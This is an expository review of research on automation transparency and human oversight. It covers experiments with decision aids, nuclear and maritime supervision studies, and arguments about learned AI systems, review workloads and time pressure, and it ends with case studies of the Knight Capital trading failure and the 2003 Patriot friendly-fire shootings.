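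When the advice was right, people who saw the calculations responded correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who saw only the scores. They also took 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision instead of 18, and reported a slightly lower workload. Among people who saw only the scores, those with the less reliable aid did worse on right advice than those with the more reliable one, but this gap disappeared among people who saw the calculations. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented disuse of the less reliable aid. That may be only part of the explanation, because a response counted as correct only if participants accepted the right plan and also correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. Some of the gain may have come from people noticing harmless errors in plans they would have accepted anyway.

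Transparency made no such difference when the advice was wrong. People using the 90 per cent reliable aid rejected 67 per cent of its wrong recommendations if they saw only the scores and 65 per cent if they saw the calculations, which contained the evidence needed to catch the mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people check a reliable aid less closely, which is a sensible way to save effort most of the time. They could not tell whether participants had skipped the calculations or had read them without understanding, and suggest using eye tracking to find out.

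Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found much the same pattern in 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, rose by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice, and they were more biased towards agreeing with the aid, as measured by the response criterion c.

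This bias is less harmful than it sounds, because it can increase without the officer accepting any more wrong advice. Suppose the officer starts accepting 95 per cent of right advice instead of 90, but still accepts 30 per cent of wrong advice. Then d′ rises from 1.81 to 2.17, while c moves from −0.38 to −0.56, which counts as more bias towards agreeing. The result is still disappointing, because people given the evidence of the aid's mistakes caught no more of them.

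### Trying to make people check

Showing an aid's confidence could help people judge when to doubt its advice. In the 2024 experiment, about half the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (90 per cent) or only "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They also made no better use of the fuller display when confidence was low.

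An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information did help pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft attribute the difference to how often each aid was right when its confidence was low. The pilots' aid was then right only 25 per cent of the time, so they could do well simply by rejecting its low-confidence advice. In the later study such advice was right 60 per cent of the time, so anyone who always rejected it would be wrong more often than right.

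Showing an automated aid's confidence also failed to help people steer a simulated ship clear of other vessels. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) sometimes paired a highly reliable aid's advice with a single measure of its confidence, based on how difficult the situation was. People who followed the advice passed other ships at a safer distance. But seeing the confidence measure didn't make people more likely to follow the advice, or make their manoeuvres safer. Operators can't check an aid's reasoning from a confidence rating, so these two experiments are weak evidence against displays that show the reasoning.

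In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and look carefully at the display. These instructions did not make their use of the aid more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, thought people might read the extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could instantly call up the fuller display for any mission. They did so on only 39 per cent of missions in the smaller experiment and 43 per cent in the larger one, and 33 of the 161 students never used it.

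In the smaller experiment, students asked for the fuller display more often on missions they had rated as difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate in either experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people avoid the effort of reading the extra information, and may also misjudge when they need it.

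A more drastic remedy is to remove the recommendation, so people have to use the information themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this by giving the same people extra information with and without a recommendation. Without the recommendation, participants could better tell whether the system's information was accurate, which suggests that they examined it more closely. But they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer, and the extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. Removing the recommendation therefore made decisions worse overall, at least when the aid was right often enough to be worth following.

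### Who benefits, and how soon

Some people gain more from transparency than others. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants used the Recommender with no, medium or high transparency. More transparency led to more accurate decisions only among those with better attentional control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. Average accuracy can therefore improve even if some operators don't benefit, which matters to employers who cannot select operators by testing their attention.

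Practice seems to matter too. In the 88-person experiment on choosing a display, everyone completed three blocks of 50 missions. Among students in their first block, those with the fuller display judged the advice no better than those with the simpler one. By the third block, the fuller display gave a clear advantage in sensitivity. Many experiments last only two or three hours, so they may underestimate how much a display can help a trained operator. However, an operator who has used a reliable aid for months may have stopped reading the display altogether, and short experiments would miss that too.

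Neither experiment on choosing a display found a significant overall gain in sensitivity from the fuller version. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected one from their earlier work, so they pooled the two results with those of four previous experiments, including one on time pressure. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more correct advice and improved their sensitivity. People also decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more. However, they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more biased towards agreeing with the aid.

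All four of the earlier experiments in the pool had found higher sensitivity with more transparency, so the pool cannot include the 2021 experiment in which sensitivity fell. It apparently leaves out the experiment with the calculator too. There may be a good reason for leaving them out, such as differences in the task, but including them would probably have made the average benefit smaller.

### When more information encourages complacency

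The Western Australian displays showed a calculation that participants could compare with the map. Other information is harder to use. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) asked participants to guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment. An aid called RoboLeader suggested route changes. It gave the suggestion alone, with a reason such as dense fog, or with both the reason and the age of the report.

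In Wright's first experiment, participants had no information of their own about the alternative route. Those who saw the reason for RoboLeader's suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. Adding the age of the report undid this gain. The age is relevant because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared, but an operator who knows the age still has to guess whether the fog is there. Wright concludes that this ambiguity encouraged complacency. Bhaskara reports that participants also gave RoboLeader somewhat higher trust ratings when they saw the age of the report than when they saw the reason alone. Trust rose while judgement got worse, which is a problem for designers who test a display by asking users how much they trust it.

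In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes on their map. They rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, whatever the display showed about its reasoning. Showing the reasons now made little difference to complacency, though ambiguous information still seemed to encourage it. Reasons apparently help most when operators know little about the situation themselves, but those operators also have the least information to check the reasons against.

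Uncertainty information had mixed effects in the early experiments. It helped Mercado's participants reject wrong advice. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues that Bhaskara describes, participants watched a simulation of a robot accompanying a group of soldiers, which the researchers paused to ask what the robot was doing and why. Participants scored highest on questions about the robot's reasons and its future when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly better than with simpler displays.

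That was the only one of the five early studies in Bhaskara's review to measure situation awareness, and none measured participants' mental models directly. Researchers usually explain the benefits of transparency by saying that people make better decisions because they understand the system better, but these experiments mostly measured decisions without testing whether understanding had improved. A participant could do better with a fuller display without understanding the aid, by learning a shortcut such as rejecting any plan that comes with a warning.

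### Why the reviews disagree

Most reviewers favour transparency. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, who found significant support for using transparency to counter the effects of being out of the loop. A systematic review of 17 controlled experiments found a general trend towards better performance and awareness, with no rise in workload when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite this review and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as evidence that greater transparency helps people use automation more accurately without taking longer or working harder.

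Dissatisfied with the existing narrative reviews, Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, statistically combined the results of ten studies. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average across studies of this kind.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the favourable reviews. Suppose six experiments find a gain of 0.5 standard deviations and four find a loss of 0.2. A reviewer who looks at the direction of the results will see a trend in favour of transparency. A statistician who weights the ten equally will get an average gain of 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.48. Since the interval includes zero, the statistician cannot tell whether there is a benefit on average.

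The reviews also combine displays that show different information, such as Mercado's reasons and Pharmer's confidence measure, and different measures of performance, such as accepting right advice, rejecting wrong advice or using less fuel. The 17-study review found that results varied with the task, the kind of system and how well the designers had built new information into the main display. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided most of this variety by pooling experiments with nearly the same task and displays, so their estimate is more consistent but applies to a much narrower range of situations.

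When an operator's job is to catch a machine's mistakes, the most useful average would be the change in how often people reject wrong advice. Mercado's result is the exception on that measure, and I would not rely on it for a system that can give wrong reasons as well as wrong recommendations. The favourable averages are better evidence that transparent displays help people accept good advice quickly, which is valuable when disuse is the main problem.

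Most participants in the Western Australian experiments were students with one task and no experience of the job. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that studies of experts in more realistic settings have generally found better performance with transparency. These studies include *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021), which tested licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators. Experts in such settings often supervise a system continuously and have to decide when to step in, so their results are not directly comparable with those of students choosing between Plan A and Plan B.

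## Do the benefits last as automation grows more complex?

Most of the displays described so far explained a single recommendation, such as which of two vehicles to send. Automation can be more complex than that in several ways. The coastguard's decision aid, for example, might gain more parts, so that it launches, steers and recharges the drone as well as recommending it. The officer might have more agents to watch, say four drones and a lifeboat that plan their own routes and adjust to one another. The situation might be harder, with three kayakers missing in fog near a ferry lane. Or the aid might have learned from thousands of past searches how to choose, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and its choices might shift as it learns from new searches.

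The difficulty of the operator's situation and the complexity of the automation can vary separately. For example, an operator may use a simple aid in very difficult conditions, or an aid that learns for a very small job. Evidence that transparency helps operators in heavy traffic is therefore weak evidence that it helps them with a system that changes.

### Nuclear crews and larger automation

The best evidence on automation with more parts comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three experiments with licensed crews in simulators of a whole nuclear power plant. In the first two, the crews ran the plant themselves while small automatic functions operated at the level of individual components. These included interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe, and controllers, which hold a quantity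 such as a water level at its target.

Functions like these can easily confuse an operator who cannot see them. If a pump does not start when ordered to, it may be broken, or an interlock may be blocking it because a valve is shut, and the operator should respond differently in each case. The transparent displays marked automatic activity next to the component concerned. Crews could also open dedicated displays to follow controllers and programs in detail, and they received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

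In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crew watched and stepped in if something interrupted it. With the ordinary displays, they had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. The transparent version added two screens showing which part of the sequence the agent was executing, what it had done, what it would do next, and any alerts.

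*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gives the fullest account of the results here. It reviews 17 experiments and finds a general trend in favour of transparency.

| | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's job | Run the plant and respond to upsets | Watch the agent and step in if needed |
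| Where the new information appeared | Beside components, on dedicated displays and in messages | On two separate agent displays |
| Noticing deviations and checking information | Better | Worse |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Achieving goals, such as completing a start-up | Better | No difference |
| Reported workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first experiment, higher in the second | No difference |

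The first two experiments strongly support transparency, because the participants were professionals doing something close to their real job and the gains were in their actions. The evidence that transparency improves awareness is weaker, because crews rated their own awareness on a questionnaire that, according to the review, may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself. The ratings did not improve in the first experiment, where messages stated which equipment had failed, but they did in the second, where messages also gave the cause.

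In the third experiment, crews with the agent displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to automation that acts as an agent.

### Why did the third experiment come out differently?

The complexity of the automation could explain why the new displays brought no benefit. A start-up procedure involves many steps and components, so perhaps the crews could not follow it however much they saw. But complexity can't explain why crews with the displays noticed less than crews without them, because the procedure was equally complicated for both.

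The change in the crew's job from running the plant to watching doesn't explain the drop either, because crews in the third nuclear experiment watched the agent under both conditions. In six other experiments where participants only monitored, however, the review found only an unclear relationship between transparency and performance or awareness.

The remaining explanation is something about the displays. In their report for the US nuclear industry, Skraaning and colleagues say that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks, and cite a 2009 simulator experiment from the same paper, presumably this one. Overload fits the results badly, since the crews reported no more workload with two extra screens than without them. Distraction fits better, because a crew with a fixed amount of attention could move some of it from the plant to the agent without feeling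 busier, and would then miss more in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that operators may lack the capacity to monitor the process and the agent at once, and that a separate display draws attention.

Separate displays are not always harmful, since the component experiments also had them. But in those experiments, an operator looking at a pump could see at a glance what the automation was doing to it. In the third experiment, the operator had to look back and forth between the plant and the agent to check on each.

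A further experiment could test this by showing the agent's activity on the plant displays, beside the components it is operating. If crews then noticed as many deviations as before, the layout caused the problem. If they still noticed fewer, following a whole procedure may take attention away from the plant. The three experiments found that one pair of displays failed with one kind of procedure automation. The broader claim that transparency weakens as automation takes over larger jobs is an extrapolation from that result.

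### Harder situations

The manoeuvres of a ship's collision-avoidance system are harder to follow in a crowded fjord than in an empty one, even when the system works the same way in both. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested whether transparency helps with this. They asked 34 navigators to interpret what such a system was doing in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four versions, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

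Navigators with more transparent displays had better situation awareness and no higher workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise care in using such displays where time is short. In complex traffic, navigators had poorer situation awareness and a higher workload, and were slower, whichever display they had.

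The one exception was level 2 awareness, which is understanding as opposed to perceiving or projecting. Here the researchers found that transparency cancelled the effect of complex traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that navigators with a basic display answer 80 per cent of questions about the system's reasoning correctly in light traffic and 60 per cent in heavy traffic. A fuller display that raised these scores to 90 and 70 would help, but heavy traffic would still lower scores by 20 points. A display that raised both scores to 90 would cancel the effect of heavy traffic.

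This is the clearest measured evidence that the benefits of transparency can last as complexity grows, and here it helped most where the navigators needed it most. The design of the displays probably contributed. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work, then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators. Few of the displays in earlier experiments were based on such close study of the job.

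But the experiment tested only whether the navigators understood the system's information and how long that took, not whether they would have taken control when they should. It also made the traffic more complex without changing the system, so it doesn't contradict the nuclear result, where the automation took on more of the work.

Another ship experiment was less encouraging. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) had nautical students and licensed navigators use a simulator with layers of labels, diagrams and simulations showing different aspects of how a collision-avoidance system worked. They measured participants' awareness of the situation by questioning them about it rather than asking for self-ratings. The layers did not improve all levels of awareness evenly, and the researchers noticed a tendency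 towards passive decision-making.

Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. That finding is useful to designers, but navigators may like these layers because they no longer have to make the predictions themselves. If so, the layers could also encourage passivity. Unlike the 34-navigator experiment, the study by Madsen and colleagues was not designed to compare light and heavy traffic, so its results are more relevant to how people use such displays than to complexity itself.

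### More systems to watch

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, studied how one person supervises more than one system. They used two kinds of system. One was an assistant that recommended unmanned vehicles, adapted from an earlier Western Australian experiment. The other kept a vessel on a set path, and the participant had to decide from four readings whether to take over.

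In the first experiment, 12 students worked with either one system at a time or two at once, and the systems were of the same kind or different kinds. Watching two systems at once raised the average workload score from about 40 to 48, even though the total number of tasks stayed the same. Students' ratings of their own awareness fell from 25 to 17, and they reported being further out of the loop. Mixing the two kinds of system raised workload slightly but reduced awareness only when students watched both systems at once, perhaps because they then needed two mental models at the same time.

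The second experiment tested whether transparency helped by having twenty-two students use the systems with a basic display (SAT level 1) and with one that also showed the systems' reasoning (level 2). With the reasoning shown, their accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 per cent, their average workload score fell from 42 to 36, and they felt more aware and less out of the loop. The gains were about the same whether the systems were alike or different.

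Xu and colleagues recommend transparency as a cost-effective way to improve teams of agents. Their results support this for two small systems, with some reservations. Students rated their own awareness and how far they were out of the loop, and people judge both badly. For the vessel, the fuller display analysed the readings to help with the diagnosis, which was the students' task. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from the system doing more of the work rather than from students understanding it better, though that is still a good reason to use such a display.

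The second experiment also did not vary the number of systems, so it can't show whether the benefit of transparency grows or shrinks as more are added. Its two systems also did not interact. The coastguard officer with four drones would have to understand why one drone turned back when another changed course, and a display that explains each drone separately might not help with that. Any claim about how well transparency works for large groups of interacting agents goes well beyond what Xu and colleagues measured.

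### Systems that learn and change

Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that people understand an AI system less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. A programmer who writes a rule can explain it to the operator, but a machine learning system finds patterns in data and may contain no distinct rule to explain. Even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it is using. Operators then have to build a mental model by watching what the system does and guessing why.

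Such guesses can fit every case so far and still be wrong. The coastguard officer might notice, over a hundred searches, that the aid chooses the drone more often after dark, and conclude that it is responding to the light. The aid might actually be responding to calm water, which is more common at night on that coast. The officer would predict its choices well until the first rough night. Endsley cites research by Druce and colleagues which found that people are prone to form highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems, and that these models are hard to correct.

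An operator's mental model may also become outdated if the system keeps learning or its developer retrains it. Endsley points out that operators may not know the system has changed, and that training on AI systems is often lacking.

Endsley's 2023 article also includes claims about what AI cannot do that are now out of date. For example, Endsley describes ChatGPT as able only to rephrase information and predict the next words, and says that machine learning copes badly with novel situations. The argument about understanding doesn't depend on these claims, because a highly capable system can still have no readable rules and can change after an update. Endsley argues that greater capability makes such systems even harder to understand. The outdated claims matter more to Endsley's conclusion that AI will not take over functions completely and so will need people to make up for its shortcomings.

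The contrast with older automation can be overstated. MCAS and the flight computers that surprised pilots all followed written rules, but such rules help only if operators get to read them and can remember them under pressure.

The benefit of readable rules is clearer after something has gone wrong. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which means operators can understand and predict the automation, from traceability, which means the plant's owner and regulator can find out how and why it failed. MCAS was incomprehensible to the pilots who faced it, but investigators could trace its actions to a sensor and a rule. A learned system may be hard both for operators to understand and for investigators to trace.

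Endsley recommends showing operators in real time how well the system is performing and how able it is to handle current and upcoming situations. A display has an advantage over training because it can keep up as the system changes. But the display needs an estimate of what the system can currently handle, and Endsley says that AI systems still need to develop an awareness of their own limits. The experiments with confidence ratings also suggest that operators may not gain much from a rating even when it is accurate.

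Endsley's argument is an inference from how people form mental models, from problems with conventional automation and from some studies of AI explanations. None of the experiments described in this section compared a learned system with a rule-based one doing the same job, or changed how a system behaved halfway through to see whether operators noticed. The inference is reasonable, but these experiments don't show how much harder a learned system is to supervise or how much of that difficulty a good display could remove.

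### Can designers hide the complexity?

Operators may never have needed to understand the whole machine. Designers can use abstraction, describing a system by what it does and leaving out how it does it. This works well for electronic stability control. If it always worked that well, a system could become vastly more complex inside while the operator's picture of it stayed simple.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a display of this kind for people supervising a ship. The ship's planner scores many possible routes by adding up penalties under seven headings, such as collision risk, breaking the traffic rules and departing from the planned course. It picks the route with the lowest total. The display compares that route with an alternative that a navigator might have expected, and gives only the most important reason for the choice.

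A simplified example, with invented penalties, shows how the display selects a reason.

| Penalty | Proposed turn | Slowing down instead |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4 | 12 |
| Breaking the traffic rules | 0 | 3 |
| Leaving the planned course or speed | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 17 |

The planner chooses the turn because its total penalty is 14, compared with 17 for the alternative. The turn's largest advantage is in collision risk, where its penalty is 8 points lower, so the display shows how much farther away the other vessel will pass, which means more to a navigator than a penalty score.

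Four experienced officers tried the display in four simulated encounters. Their feedback suggests that the comparisons helped them understand what the system was trying to achieve. They found the explanations especially valuable in complex encounters with several vessels, but said they could also add to their workload. Jose and colleagues suggest offering the explanations on demand or only in certain situations. Explanations on demand may go unread, as they did on most missions when the Western Australian students had to ask for the fuller display. With four participants, the study was a test of whether the idea is worth pursuing.

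The example also shows what abstraction can leave out. The display picks its reason only from the criteria on which the chosen route does better. The officer can see from the listed courses and speeds that the turn takes the ship further from its plan, but not that this nearly outweighed the gain in safety. A factor the planner ignores would never appear as a reason. And if the planner had the wrong position for the other vessel, the reassuring distance on the screen would be wrong too. The study avoided that problem by assuming the system knew every position perfectly.

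The nuclear experiments complicate the case for abstraction. Crews did better when they could see the interlocks and controllers, which are small, well-understood functions that a designer might think safe to hide. The agent displays in the third experiment summarised a long procedure as a list of steps, which is also a kind of abstraction, and crews who had these displays noticed less of what was happening in the plant.

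Whether the operator will ever have to step in is therefore too weak a test for hiding a detail. Nobody has to correct a working interlock, but the operator still needs to know about it when it keeps a pump from starting. A stricter test would hide a detail only if knowing it would never change what the operator ought to do.

Abstraction fails that test when the hidden part can go wrong in a way that only the operator can fix, as MCAS did. It can also fail when the conditions that made a detail irrelevant no longer hold. Designers have to foresee both, which is easier for stability control than for a system that learns. An update could make a previously irrelevant detail important without changing the operator's screen. Endsley recommends testing each new version of an AI system with human users before it goes into service, which could help developers find such details before operators have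 to.

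## What happens when a system acts faster than a person can read?

An operator who understands a system perfectly well can still be too late to correct it. To change an outcome, the operator has to complete four steps while a change is still possible:

time to notice + time to read + time to decide + time to act < time left

Timing starts when the first sign of a problem appears. Noticing lasts until the operator looks at that sign, and reading lasts until they know what it means. Deciding is choosing a response. Acting includes both giving the command and waiting for the machine to carry it out. The time available ends at the last moment when a command could still make a difference, which may be well before any harm occurs.

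Suppose one of the coastguard's drones turns towards the ferry lane and will reach it in 40 seconds. The officer takes 12 seconds to look up from another screen, 13 to read the drone's planned route, 5 to decide and 2 to send a command, and the drone needs 10 seconds to turn away. That adds up to 42 seconds, which is 2 seconds too long. An alarm that cut the noticing time to 3 seconds would leave 7 seconds to spare. But if the drone flew twice as fast and still needed 10 seconds to turn, the officer would have 3 seconds to notice the problem and read the route.

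Experiments usually measure the combined time to read, decide and press a key, in people who are already looking at the screen. In the Western Australian vehicle task, this averaged 13.5 seconds when the aid's calculations were displayed and 18 seconds when they were not. Noticing can take much longer in a real control room, where an operator may have watched an uneventful screen for hours.

Some definitions of human control already include a time limit. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites Boardman and Butcher's definition, which requires that people can make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". The definition doesn't specify how long is adequate, but the sum of the four steps does, and it differs for each task.

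### A short deadline or too many decisions

A system can leave its operator too little time for a single decision, as when a self-steering car drifts towards a lorry. It can also leave plenty of time for each decision but require too many of them. The coastguard's drones might announce every change of plan ten minutes before carrying it out, but the officer would still fall behind if changes arrived faster than one person could review them.

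Suppose two changes a minute need review and each takes the officer 45 seconds. The officer can review only one and a third changes a minute, so the backlog grows by 40 changes an hour. After 20 minutes, about 13 changes are waiting, which is ten minutes' work. From then on, if the officer reviews them in order, each new change takes effect before the officer reaches it.

A clearer display helps only by shortening the 45-second review. In the vehicle task, people who saw the calculations took a quarter less time. The same reduction here would shorten each review to just under 34 seconds, but the backlog would still grow by about 13 changes an hour.

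Even 30 seconds would not be quite enough, because work arrives unevenly. The officer cannot use a quiet spell to review changes that the drones have not yet proposed. Queueing theory gives the average wait if changes arrive at random and review times vary widely (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution):

average wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the officer's time that the reviews take up. The formula works only when u is below 1, because otherwise the queue never stabilizes.

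| Average review time | Share of the officer's time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 150% | Grows by 30 minutes every hour |
| 34 seconds | 113% | Grows by about 8 minutes every hour |
| 30 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing, but more slowly |
| 27 seconds | 90% | About 4 minutes |
| 24 seconds | 80% | About 1½ minutes |
| 15 seconds | 50% | 15 seconds |

With 24-second reviews, the officer is free for a fifth of every hour, but changes still wait a minute and a half on average. If the coastguard doubled the number of drones, reviews would need 160 per cent of the officer's time. Reading is also work, which is part of why the human factors researcher Christopher Miller doubts that busy operators can spare the effort to read explanations while a system is running.

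The calculation assumes that the officer reviews every change with the same care, but a real officer would probably start to skim as the queue grew.

### What people do when hurried

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a more transparent display protects people from time pressure. They used the vehicle task again, which involves a fair amount of reading. In the version that *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes, each mission has six scores, three weights and four map symbols, and participants had up to 25 seconds. Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds.

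When limited to 12 seconds, participants used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. The more transparent display made them more accurate, and they trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. But time pressure still made them less accurate, whichever display they had.

This is not very surprising. People who had more time took 13.5 seconds on average with a similar display, so many participants probably could not finish reading this one in 12. As in the other vehicle experiments, the display helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

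People who are short of time also check less. Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two experiments in which people screened X-ray images of luggage alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report that the time limits in these experiments were 4.5 and 9 seconds and that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Rieger and Manzey conclude in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* that time pressure makes decisions worse, and that an aid can reduce the harm only if its advice comes after the person has made their own assessment. That order is possible in luggage screening, but it is harder when the operator first learns from the machine that there is something to assess.

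Their later experiments, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), measured how much people checked for themselves. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, and the researchers tracked their mouse movements to see how much of it they searched. Time pressure made people working alone less accurate, but not those with a highly reliable automated aid. Participants searched less of the image when hurried, and also when they had the aid. Those with the aid apparently kept their accuracy under time pressure because they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. With or without time pressure, people using the aid were less accurate than the aid would have been alone.

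Time pressure can appear to improve performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on an automated aid when they had less time, and performed better if the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* draws on work by Rice and Keller to give a likely reason. People with enough time tended to ignore good advice and did worse than the automation, while hurried people followed the advice and did about as well as the automation or better. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in their luggage experiments. Where the benefit does occur, it comes mostly from people interfering less with the automation, so it doesn't help an employer who wants a person to catch the machine's rare mistakes.

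Salatino and colleagues looked for similar effects in 36 military cadets and officers, who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. They report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often participants attacked, although they had expected participants to rely more on the advice under the shorter limit. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions at 4 seconds (71 versus 73, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when an AI had advised them (69 versus 75). The frequency of attacks is a rough measure of reliance because it doesn't show whether people followed bad advice.

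### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight accepted the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) without admitting or denying its findings.

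In the preceding days Knight had installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new type of order switched it on. Power Peg no longer kept count of how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. It produced about four million trades from 212 customer orders.

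Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second. A person checking one trade a second would need 46 days without sleep to check them all, so no display could have made it possible to supervise the router trade by trade. But stopping the router took only one decision, and 45 minutes is a long time to make one decision. There was also no single deadline for stopping it. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran, so even a late decision could have prevented large further losses.

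The first signs were 97 automated emails that a Knight system sent to a group of staff from about 8:01, before trading opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that building these messages into the firm's monitoring could have prevented the event. Of the four steps, Knight got no further than noticing, although it had almost an hour and a half to read a short message.

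After the market opened, senior staff noticed something was wrong because huge positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool did not display that limit or raise an alarm when the account passed it, and heavy trading delayed the tool so much that its figures were inaccurate. The account also pooled positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the huge ones had come from.

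Knight's staff then made the problem worse. Apparently suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg started up on those as well. Nobody had read the information available before the market opened, and once it opened, staff read the information they had but misunderstood the fault. Although the trading was too fast for a person to follow, Knight lost most of its time diagnosing the problem.

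The SEC found that Knight Capital's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A rule such as "disconnect the router if this account passes its limit" would have let someone stop the losses without first tracing them to Power Peg, the old code that was causing them.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

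The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when its descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the air-defence crew's screen indicated that one was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

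The sources differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, gives about one minute. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led the army's study of human performance in the two shootings, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may be measured from different moments. The ministry's is probably more reliable for the whole decision, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the time only in passing.

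A minute is enough to read a screen, but much of what the battery's crew needed was not on it. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider airspace.

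The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know they had time to wait unless they already knew the symbol was wrong. If it was right, they had perhaps a minute to live.

The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. Hawley writes that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that the crews' training did not cover this. Knowing it might have helped them more than any extra detail on the night.

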